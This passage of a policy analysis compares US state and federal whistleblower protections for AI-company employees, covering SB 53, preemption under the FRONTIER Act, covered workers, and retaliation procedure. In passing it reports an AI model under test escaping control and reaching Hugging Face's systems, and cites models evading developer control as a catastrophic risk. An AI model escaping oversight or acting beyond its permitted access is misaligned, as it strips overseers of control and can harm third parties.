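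The sponsors may have wanted a shorter bill that could pass quickly, since they also cut the sections on the workforce and on research. They may also have expected Grassley's bill to cover whistleblowers separately. Either tactic would be defensible, but the omission leaves employees unprotected if the FRONTIER Act passes and Grassley's bill does not. It is also unusual, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds whistleblower protections in most of the state and international frameworks for frontier AI that it examined.

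Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's House sponsors, pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, and wanted new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, as Targeted News Service reported. The July version offers employees no protection, and whether the updated one does will depend on its exact wording.

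The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but does not mention whistleblowers. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so they have time to add whistleblower protections.

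Senators were also negotiating a separate AI safety bill. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described it as the most likely vehicle for action this year, though the two parties disagreed over how far it should go. Another Senate bill, which is not specific to AI, could help some AI employees indirectly. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would strengthen protection for people who work for federal contractors when a federal official orders the reprisal. The Senate passed it on May 21, according to Congress.wiki (2026), and Newsroom America listed it for the House floor on November 30. It would help an AI company's employees only where the company's government contracts bring them under it.

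This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Grassley and Obernolte would then have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers and start over in committee. SA 6115 also lapses unless the final defence bill includes it. The discussion draft and the SAFE AI outline have no formal status, so the deadline does not affect them, and their sponsors can reuse the text. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

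### What federal preemption would displace

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even where a company could obey both federal and state rules. Both are forms of preemption. A preempted state statute stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it.

AI companies have an interest in preemption because they would otherwise have to follow several states' rules on the same models. The main objection is that a federal law could replace stronger state rules with weaker ones or none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package. LawAI describes Obernolte, the House sponsor of the whistleblower bill, as the driving force behind that moratorium.

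Obernolte's later proposals are narrower. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use models, and kept laws that apply to everyone. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the bill to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 the most.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes a different approach. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

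1. what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks and how it manages them;
2. audits and other checks by outsiders;
3. a developer's reports of safety incidents to government.

States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that deploy AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. The ban has no expiry date. The sponsors evidently read it as covering existing laws, although the word "new" might suggest otherwise. Their summary names all three state frontier laws among those the bill would override, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

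Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors reject preempting state laws. Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections.

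### Whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would affect the two kinds of report differently.

Protection for a report about danger doesn't depend on the company having a reporting duty. If an engineer tells the California Attorney General that a persistent user can defeat their company's biosecurity safeguards one time in five, any protection would come from the danger reported, even if the company no longer had to give the state a transparency report. This protection would disappear only if the FRONTIER Act preempted the whistleblower sections themselves.

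The text of section 9 suggests that it would not. The first and third areas concern disclosures and reports by a developer, which the bill defines as an entity that builds, trains or owns AI models. An engineer who takes test results to the Attorney General is not the developer, and usually acts against the developer's wishes. The second area concerns outside audits. A ban on firing the engineer does not fit naturally into any of the three areas. It is an employment rule, and California's legislators first proposed it without any reporting duties attached.

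A company could argue that the bill preempts SB 53's whistleblower sections. Those sections apply only to frontier developers, so the exception for general laws doesn't cover them. The bill also bars obligations "with respect to" the three areas, and a court could read that phrase broadly enough to include rules about who may disclose a developer's safety information. The duty to run an anonymous internal channel looks more vulnerable to preemption than the ban on retaliation, because it requires the company to set up a procedure for handling risk information. But employees make those disclosures to the company, while section 9 covers disclosures by the company. On balance, the whistleblower sections would probably survive.

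The Great American AI Act's effect on California's statute would have been harder to predict. A company could argue that the statute "specifically regulates" the development of very large models because it applies only to businesses that train them. California could reply that the statute regulates how those businesses treat their staff. But in return, the draft Act would have given employees federal protection, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not provide.

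The second kind of report is much more vulnerable. Suppose the company promised in its published framework not to release a model whose safeguards fail this often, and the engineer reports that it released one anyway. Today the engineer would be reporting a violation of SB 53. If the FRONTIER Act displaced the state's framework rules, California could no longer enforce the promise, and the company could argue that there was no violation to report.

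The FRONTIER Act would also require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the broken promise would violate federal law. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects reports of federal as well as state violations and would remain in force under the exception for general laws, so the engineer would keep some protection. Employees in states with weaker general laws might have no similar protection.

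This substitute may take effect later than preemption does. The bill gives companies at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but section 9 does not delay preemption to match. For up to a year or so, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules before the federal ones began, and the engineer's report might concern a promise that no law required the company to keep.

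The other weakness is that a court could strike down the federal duties and leave preemption standing. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the two together. It expects a legal challenge to the transparency requirements, similar to those that NetChoice, a technology trade association, has brought against other laws. NetChoice has often argued that such laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. If the challenge succeeded, there would be no enforceable duty at either the federal or state level, and an employee in California would have to rely on the protection for reports of catastrophic danger. The Canary Institute's analysis notes that Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends preemption if the federal duties end.

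Congress could avoid most of these problems by passing whistleblower protections alongside the FRONTIER Act. Grassley's bill would protect employees nationwide who report dangers or federal violations. But Gitau and colleagues point out that, on its own, it could leave employees who report violations of state AI law unprotected. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 or SB 315 would still need the state's protection.

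### Who supports the protections, and who objects

The bill has a wider range of supporters than most AI proposals. Coons argues that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public. Grassley argues that whistleblowers help Congress keep up with a fast-moving industry. In announcing the bill, they also cited the industry's restrictive exit agreements.

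The outside supporters have different priorities. Established whistleblower and anti-fraud organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center and The Anti-Fraud Coalition, want AI workers to have sector-specific protection like that of employees in other industries. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's president stresses investors as well as safety. Both organisations have close ties to lawyers who represent whistleblowers, so they have some professional interest in new claims, though this doesn't make them wrong about the gap in the law.

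AI safety groups care more about early warning. Encode AI describes the bill as a "safety valve" that would bring national security concerns to regulators before harm occurs. The Center for AI Policy's director argued that the federal government needs truthful information about dangers to public health and safety.

Consumer, labour and digital rights groups joined later. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published a summary of a letter from 22 groups, among them the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology, to Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee holding the bill. The groups argued that insiders have repeatedly warned about new technologies before regulators did, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. The letter's examples can't settle whether insiders disclose information early enough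 to be useful, because cases where employees stayed silent go unrecorded.

Sayidali and colleagues also argue that Congress should protect AI whistleblowers before a disaster comparable to those that led to earlier financial laws. Congress added whistleblower protections through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and through the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They want Congress to act sooner on AI because OpenAI's exit agreements have already shown how companies can silence people.

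Opposition to the whistleblower sections is harder to find than opposition to the bills that contain them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and technology trade associations opposed both it and SB 53, but they mainly objected to safety duties, liability and separate rules in each state. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Some companies may object to whistleblower protection privately, because campaigning openly against it would lead people to ask what they were hiding, particularly after the dispute over OpenAI's contracts.

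Companies can plausibly object that employees may disclose trade secrets or dangerous details. Managers may also fear that any dispute over safety will become a legal claim if they later dismiss the employee for poor work. These are good reasons to define protected reports carefully and keep them confidential, but weaker reasons to have no protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have already accepted some whistleblower protections in Europe by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

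The supporters' larger difficulty is preemption of state laws, which divides people who agree on protecting whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, endorsed Grassley's bill. But in the week that Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which includes whistleblower protections, ARI was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but rejected the preemption. He argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

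Whistleblower protection may also be easy to drop because few of its supporters treat it as essential. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), ARI and a coalition of other groups set out their minimum demands for a federal AI law: binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to do more. They listed whistleblower protections separately, among other important measures that deserved Congress's attention.

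## What may be reported and who may report it

A whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a hazard only if the law covers both the subject of the report and the person making it. SB 53 would probably cover the engineer with the biosecurity results on both points. It might not cover a colleague who found a different hazard, or who found the same one while doing a different job.

### Violations of law and lawful dangers

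Some whistleblower laws protect only reports that the employer has broken the law, while others also protect reports of a danger even if the employer has broken no law.

California's general whistleblower statute is limited to violations of law. Section 1102.5, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and it applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most safety staff.

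SB 53 added section 1107.1, which applies only to covered employees. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

Section 20 of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses almost the same test. But the state's general Whistleblower Act already goes further. Since 2025 it has protected any employee who believes in good faith that the employer is violating the law, or that its practices pose a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", even if that danger isn't catastrophic. SB 315 therefore makes few new dangers reportable. It mainly adds a ban on contracts that silence employees, a notice of rights and an anonymous internal channel.

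New York's general law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, similarly protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice violates a law, rule or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". In the U.S. Senate text, an AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The employee doesn't have to show that whoever acquired the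 AI would harm anyone. SB 53 has no equivalent category, but a large developer would violate it by ignoring the security practices in its own framework.

Technology companies' trade associations wanted California to protect only reports of illegal activity. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that this bright-line rule would show everyone which reports the law protects. They wrote that researchers try new things and often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective.

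The phrase does leave room for argument, but New York and Illinois already apply nearly identical wording to employers in every industry, so California was not trying something new. A bright-line rule would also have left employees unprotected where published reports are weakest, because a company has no duty to disclose most lawful dangers.

### How large and how definite the danger must be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and has about three decades of case law, according to Gitau and colleagues. California's law reverses the two adjectives, with no obvious difference in meaning. The federal appeals court that hears most of these cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be.

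An employee who reports that the company is "racing" and neglecting safety has probably not described a specific danger. A report that a persistent user can get past a named model's biosecurity safeguards one time in five is much more specific, because it identifies the model, the failure and the kind of harm that could follow.

Under SB 53 the danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. Besides threatening more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of three things:

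1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

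Because of these limits, SB 53's danger test does not cover every incident that a company must report. If a company loses control of a model and one person is injured, the company must report a critical safety incident. But the test would not protect an employee who warned the day before that such an accident was likely, because one injury is not a catastrophe. LawAI criticises this gap because also protecting warnings of critical safety incidents could help prevent them.

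### Reasonable belief and good faith

None of these laws requires the employee to be right, though New York's once did, at least in part. In *Bordell v. General Electric Co* (Counsel Stack, 1996), an employee who had reported a concern to the Department of Energy conceded that General Electric had not violated any law, but argued that his reasonable belief that it had was enough. New York's highest court ruled against him because the statute then required a real violation. The state has since rewritten the section to protect reasonable beliefs.

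"Reasonable cause to believe" is partly an objective test. It depends on whether someone with the employee's knowledge and experience could sensibly have reached the same conclusion. "Good faith" is mainly a test of honesty, and an employee can pass it with a sincere but poorly supported belief. The engineer, who has an honest worry and test results to support it, would pass both tests. A colleague with only a sincere hunch might pass the good-faith test but fail the other.

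SB 53 uses both standards. A covered employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

Some employees' lawyers dislike the good-faith standard, even though it sounds easier for employees to meet. Cass Casper, an employment lawyer quoted in Disparti Law Group's *New Illinois Whistleblower Laws Protections 2025 Update* (2025), called Illinois's new standard a loss for workers because employers can now argue in every case that the employee did not report in good faith. The worry is plausible because a company disputing an employee's honesty has reason to search for grudges, whereas reasonableness depends largely on what the employee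 knew. An engineer who had recently missed a promotion might prefer to argue about whether test results supported the report than about their own motives.

Reasonable belief is especially important for reports of missing filings. Companies send incident reports to California confidentially, so an employee may reasonably believe that the company failed to report an incident when it did report it. Section 1102.5 would still protect the employee. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff what they have filed.

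### The "failure to appropriately respond" condition

The federal bill protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if the employee reasonably believes the danger has not received an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition. They argue that it is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, and that courts could take years to decide what an appropriate response is. Meanwhile, employees would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

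There is a reasonable case for the condition. Safety teams at AI companies routinely look for dangers, and companies act on many of the results. Without the condition, an employee could take a bad test result to Congress even if the company had just postponed a release because of it. The condition steers employees toward reporting hazards that nobody is dealing with, which official reports are most likely to miss. It also reduces the number of reports that contain dangerous details. The burden on employees is lighter than it may appear, because they need only reasonably believe that the response was inadequate.

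However, the condition works badly for the first report of a danger. When the engineer first tells a manager about the test results, the company has had no chance to respond, so the engineer cannot be reporting a failure to respond. The company could fire the engineer that afternoon and argue that the bill did not apply. A court might reject this argument, but the engineer would have to take the risk. Employees also may not know how the company is responding, particularly if another team is handling the problem.

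New York has a simpler way to give companies a chance to respond. Employees must generally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent danger and likely concealment. Employees know whether they have told a supervisor, but they can only guess whether a court will consider a response appropriate. A drawback of New York's rule is that it can alert a hostile employer early. But if Congress wants to give companies a first chance to fix problems, this kind of rule would do that better than the present wording.

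### The same cases under each law

The table shows how the laws differ in particular cases. "Yes" means that the subject of the report qualifies, assuming that the person making it also qualifies and has the required belief. In the first three cases and the sixth, the company has broken no law. For those cases, the Illinois and New York entries also assume that the danger is specific enough.

| Case | California § 1102.5 | SB 53 § 1107.1 and SB 315 § 20 | Illinois Whistleblower Act | New York § 740 | Federal bill |
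|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk of 49 deaths | No | No, unless serious injuries bring the total above 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response is inadequate |
| Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response is inadequate |
| A cyberattack directed by a human | No | No | Yes, if it endangers people | Yes, if it endangers people | Yes, if the response is inadequate |
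| A false statement in a published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it violates the RAISE Act or another law | Only if it violates federal law or reveals a neglected danger |
| An unreported critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the RAISE Act applies | Only if it violates federal law or reveals a neglected danger |
| A small chance of a very large harm | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
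| The July 2026 Hugging Face incident | Possibly, under other laws | Possibly, as a sign of catastrophic risk | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if the response was inadequate |

LawAI uses the example of 49 deaths to show how unusual SB 53's threshold is, since New York's law can cover a serious danger to a single person. In practice, an accident that killed 49 people would probably seriously injure enough others to pass the threshold. The larger problem is that employees can rarely predict casualties this precisely, and may keep quiet for fear that the danger they report would fall below the threshold.

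The single-incident rule could exclude much larger harms. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice that is likely to kill several hundred users over a year, one at a time. That risk would not meet the test in California's law or in section 20 of Illinois's. It would not qualify even if all the deaths happened in a single incident, because bad medical advice isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

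SB 53's danger test covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An employee who found that criminals could easily use the company's model to shut down hospitals would therefore have no protection under that test, even though the attack could kill many people. The threat to patients would probably be enough in New York or Illinois, but a purely financial attack would be harder to fit within "public health or safety". The federal bill could reach more attacks because it also covers dangers to national security.

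The pattern reverses for false statements and unreported incidents. Both violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports them. The federal bill is the weakest of the laws here because it covers only federal violations. SB 53 makes an exception for good-faith statements, but an employee who reports a false statement needs only reasonable cause to believe that the exception doesn't apply. In Illinois, the ban on false statements starts in January 2027, a year before large developers must publish and follow a framework. An employee who reports a company's broken promise during that year may therefore need to show that the company also misled someone about it.

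A small chance of a very large harm is the hardest case. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people means 100 expected deaths, about twice as many as the certain loss of 49 people. None of the laws specifies how likely a danger must be. SB 53 requires the risk to be "material", and a company could argue that 1 in 10,000 is too remote. An employee could answer that nobody would ignore those odds with a million lives at stake. Federal courts consider severity as well as likelihood, which helps the employee somewhat. But the probability is usually unknown, and two competent researchers' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

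In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would mean OpenAI did not violate the law by failing to report it. A covered employee could still have reported it as evidence of danger, since a model that escapes control and attacks another company does two of the things SB 53 lists. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a similar failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That seems much easier to argue after July than before, but no court has decided the question.

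### Covered employees in SB 53

SB 53's danger test protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI describes two ways to read this phrase.

SB 53's reference to employees who address the risk of critical safety incidents could, on a broad reading, cover a substantial share of a company's staff. The law's whistleblower sections define these incidents to include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to property loss. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing that risk. On a narrow reading, the phrase could cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks.

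The broad reading seems more likely to prevail. In the text reproduced by AGORA, SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered. But a court may have to settle the question, and the employee who brings that case will already have been fired or punished in some other way. The argument for covering security staff is also weaker in Illinois, where theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

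The engineer on the testing team assesses risk, so they should qualify under either reading. An engineer who trains models and notices the same flaw by chance might not qualify, and a lawyer who reads the test results while editing the transparency report might not either.

Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53. Section 1107.1, as published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), expressly preserves their rights under section 1102.5. They can sometimes report a danger as a violation, for example by showing that the company has broken a promise in its safety framework. But the company decides what the framework promises. An employee who sees the company ignore a failed test has a violation to report if the framework promises to delay any model that fails that test, but may have nothing to report if it promises only to "consider" test results. A vague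 framework therefore reduces protection for most of the staff and gives the public less information.

The employer must also qualify. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only xAI and OpenAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. More companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since, but an employee may not know how much computing power went into a model. The general state laws and the federal bill have no computing threshold, so they avoid this problem.

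### How amendments narrowed SB 53

SB 53 originally protected many more people. *CalCompute* (2025), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysed a version in April that let any employee of a covered developer report a "critical risk", defined as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries (twice the final figure) or over $1 billion in damage. But the harm did not have to come from a single incident, and any cyberattack counted, including one directed by a human. A later version, described in another California Legislature analysis, also protected contractors.

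Most of the narrowing came in early September, shortly before the final votes. According to the California Legislature's list of recent amendments, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the exceptions for public information, lost share value and lawful federal activity. Between September 2 and 5, they also restricted the protections to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

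It is unclear who asked for these changes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information.

The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported early drafts, criticised the final version. The newspaper went further and reported that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. It appears to have confused two parts of the law. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm by definition, but that definition determines what companies must report and which employees the law covers. A covered employee who reports a danger is protected even if no one has been hurt yet.

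### Contractors and former staff

SB 53's exclusion of contractors may matter more than its limit on which employees are covered. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that frontier companies frequently use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A contract red-teamer might discover the same problem as a covered employee but have no claim under SB 53.

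Some contractors could argue that they are really employees. LawAI thinks this might work for people who serve one company full-time on long contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's broad definitions of "employee" and joint employer, and advises AI developers to check that their contractors' practices comply too. Section 1102.5 also applies to certain businesses that use workers supplied by another company, so some agency staff who report violations are protected from retaliation by both companies. These routes give little assurance to a freelancer who must decide soon whether to report.

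Other laws are clearer about contractors. New York's law covers individual independent contractors who are not employers themselves, and the federal bill covers independent contractors in general. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/5* treats anyone a company permits to work as an employee unless they meet all three of these conditions: they are free from the company's control, they work outside its usual business or premises, and they have an independent trade or business. A red-teamer who works in the company's office under a manager's direction would therefore probably count as an employee.

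New York and the federal bill also cover former employees, who may still fear lawsuits or bad references. Illinois prohibits employers from intentionally interfering with a former employee's next job. SB 53 doesn't mention former staff, but section 1102.5 bars a new employer from punishing someone for a protected report about a previous employer. This could matter because a whistleblower from one AI company is quite likely to apply to another.

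### Outside evaluators

Researchers at independent testing organisations may know more about a model's dangers than most of the developer's staff. Gitau and colleagues write that these researchers might, for example, see a company publish only its favourable results or design an evaluation to understate what a model can do. But they usually work for the testing organisation, which may have an unpaid partnership with the developer. The developer is not their employer under any of these laws.

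The protection that outside evaluators do have depends on who punishes them. Suppose an evaluator tells a federal agency that a developer is ignoring a serious danger, and the developer complains to the testing organisation. Under the federal bill, the organisation could not fire the evaluator for the report, because the bill does not require the AI violation to be the employer's own. New York's and Illinois's laws would be less useful, since they refer to the employer's activities, policies or practices. Neither the bill nor the state laws would stop the developer from ending the partnership or refusing to work with that evaluator again, and a small testing organisation that depends on access to models might consider this the greater threat.

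Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also prohibit retaliation by any organisation that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract. Congress did something similar for employees of federal contractors in 2013. A developer could reasonably object that it must remain free to change evaluators. A court would therefore have to decide whether a change was an ordinary commercial decision or a reprisal. Courts already make similar judgements when a company dismisses an employee.

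### Visa holders and family members

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, such as the H-1B. If they lose their jobs, they may also lose the right to stay in the country, often within about two months. The federal bill does not mention immigration status. Its ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might cover withdrawing a visa petition as punishment, but the researcher would have to leave long before a court decided.

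New York and Illinois treat an employer's threat to report a worker or their family to the immigration authorities as retaliation. This helps people whose immigration status is in doubt, but a researcher with a valid visa faces a different threat, since the employer can end the sponsorship by ending the job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers who can credibly show retaliation stay and work for up to two years while their complaint is pending. This protection would have to begin early to be useful, so some people who receive it would later lose their cases.

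An employer can also put pressure on a whistleblower's family. LawAI notes that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect relatives. Section 1102.5 does protect a family member who works for the same employer, but only if the whistleblower reported a violation. If an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, their spouse could therefore be fired even if the employee keeps their job.

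### What narrow definitions did to Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, shows how much a law's definition of covered employees can matter. It protected employees who reported fraud at public companies, but the Department of Labor took the view that it did not automatically cover employees of their subsidiaries, through which large companies often employ people.

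By September 2008, the department had ruled for whistleblowers in 17 of 1,273 complaints and dismissed 841, according to Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), which attributed most of the dismissals to the department's position on subsidiaries. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) counted 25 successful claims and 1,066 dismissals by June 2010. Corporate defence lawyers blamed the quality of the complaints, and some were no doubt poor, but the department never assessed the merits of those it dismissed because of which subsidiary the employee worked for. Congress extended the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010.

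Protection for contractors' employees took longer to settle. The plaintiffs in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* had worked for private companies that managed mutual funds. Sarbanes-Oxley barred public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) explains, but it did not specify whose employee. An appeals court limited the protection to employees of the public company itself. In March 2014 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, ruling that the protection also covers contractors' employees, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014).

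Besides its textual argument, the majority reasoned that the narrow reading would have exempted the whole mutual fund industry, because almost all mutual funds have no employees of their own and rely on outside advisers, according to Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). The Court also noted that fear of retaliation was the main reason employees of Enron's contractors were deterred from reporting. The dissenting justices worried that the ruling would reach absurdly far, perhaps even to a babysitter whose employer worked for a public company. The majority saw little evidence that such cases would arise.

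AI companies could unintentionally end up in the same position as the mutual funds. If a developer hires outside firms to do most of its dangerous-capability testing, few of the people who see the worst results will be its covered employees. A California court would also find it harder to protect the outside firms' workers than the Supreme Court did in *Lawson*, because Sarbanes-Oxley mentioned contractors and was ambiguous about whether it covered their employees, whereas California's legislators deliberately removed contractors from SB 53.

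SB 53 could also have the same problem with subsidiaries that Sarbanes-Oxley had. It counts affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but its ban on retaliation mentions only the frontier developer. If one company in a corporate group trains the model and another employs the safety researchers, a lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't protect the researchers. Courts may well reject this argument, but Congress took eight years to fix the problem in Sarbanes-Oxley.

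### The case for limits

Some restrictions still make sense. LawAI acknowledges that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports. Gandhi argues that protecting too many people will lead to more abuse of the law and make companies worry about trade secrets and public disputes.

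False alarms also take up regulators' time. Suppose, for illustration, that safety staff send the state 10 reports of danger a year, of which five are sound, and that everyone else would send 100, of which another five are sound. Protecting everyone would double the number of real hazards reported, but only one report in eleven would be sound, down from one in two. An office with two qualified investigators might then miss some of the hazards it would otherwise have caught, while an office with twenty would be much better off with all 110 reports.

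But denying some employees protection is a crude way to improve the quality of reports. Although they can still report, companies can punish them for it, so those who do will tend to be the ones who can best afford to lose their jobs, whether or not they know the most. The reasonable-cause standard deals with weak reports more directly, because protection depends on the evidence the employee had. It would protect a training engineer with convincing test results but not a safety researcher with a groundless theory.

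Restricting protection to safety staff also makes a company's safety team the main check on its own work. Members of a team that designed the biosecurity safeguards may be slow to accept that the safeguards fail, and an engineer from another department might see the problem more clearly. The trade-secret objection is stronger, but legislators can address it by controlling where a report goes and what it contains. Too few people know about a hazard as it is, and excluding contractors and most employees makes it more likely that none of them will report it.

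## Proving retaliation and what a winning employee recovers

An engineer who reports a covered danger to a protected recipient can still lose in court, because they must also prove that the report contributed to their dismissal. Suppose the engineer with the biosecurity results is a covered employee, reports them to the California Attorney General, and loses their job 40 days later. The company knows about the report but blames a reorganisation.

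### From dismissal to a hearing

In California the engineer can sue directly under section 1107.1. The text published by FindLaw sets no deadline for suing, so the state's general time limits would apply. The engineer could instead complain to the Labor Commissioner, normally within one year of the retaliation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. That June 2026 list of the laws the Commissioner enforces includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The omission may be an oversight, since SB 53 mentions administrative proceedings, but an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law would be safer going to court.

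The company may be able to keep the case out of court. Many employers require new staff to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which means no jury and usually no public record. SB 53 does not forbid this requirement. Another section of the Labor Code bars employers from making a job conditional on giving up the right to sue, but an injunction stops the Commissioner from enforcing that section against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act.

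The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would override such agreements. It would not let the engineer go straight to court, though. The bill sends complaints to the Department of Labor under a procedure borrowed from an aviation safety law, which the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reproduces in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. It works as follows:

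1. The engineer files a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation.
2. The department has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it orders the company to take the engineer back. The company can object and ask for a hearing, but its objection does not suspend the reinstatement.
3. An administrative law judge hears the case. Either side can then appeal to the department's review board and eventually to a federal court of appeals, as OSHA explains.
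4. If the department has reached no final decision after 180 days, and the engineer has not delayed it in bad faith, the engineer can start again in a federal district court and ask for a jury.

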